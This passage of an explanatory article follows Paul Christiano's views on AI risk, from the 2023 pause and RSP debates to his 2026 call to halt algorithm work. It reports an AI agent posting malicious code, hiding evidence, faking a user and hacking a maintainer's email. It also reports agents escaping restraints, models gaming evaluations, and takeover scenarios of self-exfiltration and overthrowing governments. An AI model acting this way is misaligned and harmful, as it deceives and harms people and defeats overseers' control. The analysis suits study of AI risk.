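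The argument then turned to whether experts should publicly ask for what they think is ideal or what they think is achievable. One reader compared supporting RSPs to campaigning for a minimum wage, saying that someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 as the more realistic demand, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who had done policy work in Washington agreed that people who withhold their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but thought that "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. Another reader wondered whether most people at the organisations under attack believed that progress should stop. If they didn't, demanding that they confess would treat ordinary disagreement as dishonesty.

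In a comment on Christiano's post, one reader wanted his remark about a global pause "shouted from the rooftops". The reader argued that the public would otherwise take "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) to mean that pressing ahead was as safe as possible, when the world was running huge risks because politicians would not coordinate. Someone else objected that movements hurt themselves when they make scientists endorse the most extreme policy, and compared this to requiring every climate scientist to call for the end of capitalism. The reply was that an expert can say a measure would work without endorsing it, and can describe both the ideal policy and the achievable one in the same document. Critics wanted ARC Evals and every company with an RSP to describe both.

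Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, took a position similar to Christiano's in his post *We're Not Ready* (2023), after disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president. He wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but that RSPs could win over people who thought the danger remote or manageable. He was somewhat more favourable than Christiano to one country acting alone. He guessed that an American moratorium on the largest training runs would probably be good even without limits on hardware, because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat was. He also worried that people might think he opposed a pause because he was not campaigning for one.

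Critics of this caution objected to withholding support for a good pause because it was unlikely, but not to withholding it because the pause would turn out badly. Christiano had both reasons, since he thought a global pause would work but was unlikely, and that a Western halt to training might backfire. His post shows that an expert can state these views and still campaign for something more modest. The critics were right to ask companies and their advisers for the same candour wherever they promoted RSPs, because few politicians would read a long post on a specialist forum.

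## Christiano's 2026 call to halt work on better algorithms

In November 2026 Christiano said that AI developers should immediately stop improving their training algorithms and not resume until they could protect their models and research from theft. He thought the chance of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Three years earlier he had considered it defensible for a company with a good enough plan to carry on.

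He had worked for the US government for much of the time in between. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 he was running ARC again. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also remained a senior technical advisor at the center.

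On 9 September 2026, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of OpenAI, which he had left in 2021. He was also joining the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents had recently broken out of their restraints and into outside computer systems without its researchers knowing.

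### His warning on joining the board

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In a footnote, he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these estimates were his beliefs and did not come from a model.

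Christiano worried about what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research. Each improvement in training would then yield more and better AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. Diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power would both slow this feedback loop. Christiano called the evidence very uncertain but thought the loop might be strong enough to overcome both, producing what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Six months could then bring more algorithmic progress than the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He believed this would lead to superintelligence. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate its research within 18 months. Christiano's own forecast ranged from several months to several years.

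He combined this with an older concern about training. Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and an agent may learn that it gets more by evading human control and covering its tracks. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that this possibility was more than theoretical. If people built superintelligence without much more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and "then most people could die".

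### The Hinton Lectures

From 9 to 11 November, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series on AI safety hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within the next three years. If development continued as fast as possible, he said, the chance was "something like a coin flip".

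Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition left out his 2023 condition about what the AI systems in control value.

Christiano thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if humans could no longer maintain a habitable environment. He had raised both possibilities in his arguments with Soares in 2023. He thought even a takeover that killed nobody would end human self-determination.

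Wells's subtitle attributes to Christiano the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is stronger than the remark it seems to be based on. Christiano said that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. The most likely cause can still be less likely than all the others combined. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths there, so the remark implies about a one-in-four chance of dying from AI, or somewhat more. That is well above the 11% he gave in 2023 for a takeover in which most people die.

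His main example of misbehaviour came from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) described how a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence, created a fake user to vouch for the code and hacked the maintainer's email. Christiano blamed training that rewards models for scoring well on a task rather than for helping people. The agent was still trying to complete its assignment, so the incident is better evidence that AI agents will deceive people who obstruct them than that they want power for its own sake.

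On the second night he explained why a government might find it hard to shut such systems down. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quoted him saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. A person on the street would not know whether the problem was the AI or a government or company abusing it, and human researchers might not know much more. BetaKit reported that he expected large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so that people would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

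On the last night Christiano said that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. This is a serious problem for the responsible scaling policies he had defended in 2023, because a model that detects a test could hide a dangerous capability, and the developer would continue developing it.

The subject that night was governance. The programme in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* lists scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation as ways to manage the risk. Christiano had asked for much the same in September, when he wrote that an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries. In the meantime, he thought developers could do a lot on their own by slowing down where necessary, working towards common standards and publishing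 evidence about the risks and how well their protections worked. In Toronto he hoped governments would slow AI development, but thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if they did.

### The argument about theft

Christiano made a more specific demand in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026), published on 16 November. He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Patel's summary describes it as powerful enough to overthrow the government. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarised how AI agents working inside a company might gain control of it and copy themselves out, after which billions of copies would seize the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government.

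Christiano wanted developers to stop improving their algorithms, the methods by which they train models. The argument runs as follows:

1. If AI systems start to improve AI very quickly, developers will probably reach a point where they can't control what they are building. They will then need to slow down.
2. Their security is too weak to keep what they have built to themselves.
3. A rival state such as China could therefore steal a model, or the methods for building one, and race ahead while the developer waited.
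4. Slowing down would then be so costly that the developer might not do it, even if it could see its models going off the rails.
5. Better algorithms bring that moment closer and give a thief more to steal. Developers should therefore fix their security before they improve their algorithms any further.

Christiano cited breaches as examples of the companies' weak security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They had reached internal chat or shared code, which was enough access to extract most of the work on algorithms. If amateurs can do this, a state's intelligence service presumably can too. Christiano thought fixing the problem would take at least months, possibly six to twelve.

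It makes sense to single out algorithms because they are harder to contain than a model's weights. The weights are a very large file, so a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its computers. A better training method may be a few lines of code, or an idea one engineer can explain to another. Christiano pointed out that such methods spread "even normally", without any theft. He said of work that others could so easily pick up or steal, "I think they should stop that right now."

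Christiano also said that improving algorithms with the current security was bad for US national security. That argument doesn't depend on believing in a takeover, so it might persuade an official who dismisses that risk. His new demand was still for a conditional pause, because it would end when developers had adequate protection, but he now thought the companies' poor security already met the condition for stopping.

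Some of the argument is open to question. A pause would not protect the algorithms that developers already have. It would also give rivals six to twelve months to catch up on their own, so it helps only if they would otherwise gain more from stealing new American methods than they would gain from the delay. That is plausible if AI research is about to accelerate sharply, but much less so otherwise. Christiano's earlier worry that chips would accumulate during a pause also applies, though less to a pause of under a year than to the long one he discussed in 2023.

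Better security would not solve alignment either. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thought that no single existing approach was more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. The hope was that AI systems would work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. A developer that could safely pause for a few months partway through would have a better chance of finding out whether the AI systems had succeeded.

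### Comparing the estimates with 2023

Christiano's estimates from 2023 and 2026 cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless.

| Date | Outcome | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | No calendar date | The effort he expected people to make | 22% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Next year | All things considered | 4% |
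| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Next three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Next three years | Development as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | Next year | No slowdown | About one in three |

Christiano's one-year figure of 10% was a choice between 10% and 1% rather than an exact estimate, so it does not necessarily show a rise from the 4% figure of two months earlier. In ratio terms, 4% is closer to 10% (2.5 times as large) than to 1% (a quarter as large). He added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions.

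The three-year figure probably rose. If he still put the overall risk at 15%, and the risk at full speed at 50%, he could have put the chance of going at full speed at no more than 30%, even if every slower course were safe. He thought slower courses were also very dangerous, so his estimate would have to be lower still, and little in his remarks that week suggests he was that confident of a slowdown.

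The clearest change since 2023 is in the timing. His 22% was for a takeover at any time, and 15% over three years is compatible with it. The coin-flip estimate is far above 22%, but it assumes development at full speed. Its nearest equivalent from 2023 is his 50% for a takeover by systems that humans build if nobody tried to avoid it, although racing ahead is not quite the same as making no effort. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's remark about how his audience would die suggests that he may also have become more pessimistic about the outcome.

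In September, Christiano attributed the change to the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. In October, AI systems produced many mathematical results, which he thought had surpassed the previous decade of advances. He told Patel that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of results in about a month. In Toronto he said that for many people this was "an extremely alarming warning shot", and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but companies are also putting far more money and attention into automating it.

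The analogy is reasonable as a warning, but it doesn't establish a date. A computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas researchers often need an expensive training run to find out whether a new method works. If those runs are the bottleneck, a large supply of clever AI researchers will speed up progress less than it did in mathematics.

### Objections to the forecast and the pause

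Christiano admitted that his view that algorithm work should stop was not widely held. Others think his dates are too early. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of that debate, put the chance of the same explosion above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Neither was answering Christiano, but his estimate of a one-in-three chance within a single year is far closer to Kokotajlo's view. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between them was not huge and that society needed a serious plan in either case.

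That debate also included the objection that a pause now would come before people understood what was at stake, and that more alarming evidence might win support for a longer and better enforced halt. On Christiano's argument, waiting would let developers go on producing methods that others could steal, and the best moment to stop might come too late for anyone to recognise it.

Amodei, who rejected a pause later that month, gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI brings great benefits, and he believed that people could build it safely. He would stop if he no longer believed that. Both men worried about authoritarian states gaining the technology, but Amodei feared that a pause would let them overtake American developers, while Christiano feared that continuing with poor security would let them steal it. Which of them is right depends largely on how much a foreign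 state can steal, and neither has published an estimate of that.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that a short halt would not be enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. They thought making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Christiano's halt of six to twelve months would be a start on their plan, but he proposed it to fix security, while they wanted a pause to last until alignment was much better understood.

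That summer, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had made a weaker demand. In a letter quoted in *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), had 1,134 names on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei was among them, which shows that a person can support pacing and oppose a pause. Christiano would not be expected to have signed, because the letter was for employees of these companies and he had not yet joined OpenAI's board. In September, however, he wrote that he "resonated with" a post on the dangers of rapid self-improvement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had signed the letter.

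One objection is that Christiano helps oversee OpenAI, which is still doing the work he says developers should stop. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views. In September he had written that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He also thought that a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, though he did not describe anyone's position.

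That is a fair reason to want a seat on the committee, but OpenAI could still gain a reputation for caution from his presence while changing little. His government work adds another conflict of interest. *OpenAI新任董事会高官* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, noted that he would keep his post at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, after helping to lead the government's safety tests of models from OpenAI and other companies. Christiano himself advised the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment counts for little until OpenAI improves its security or slows down.
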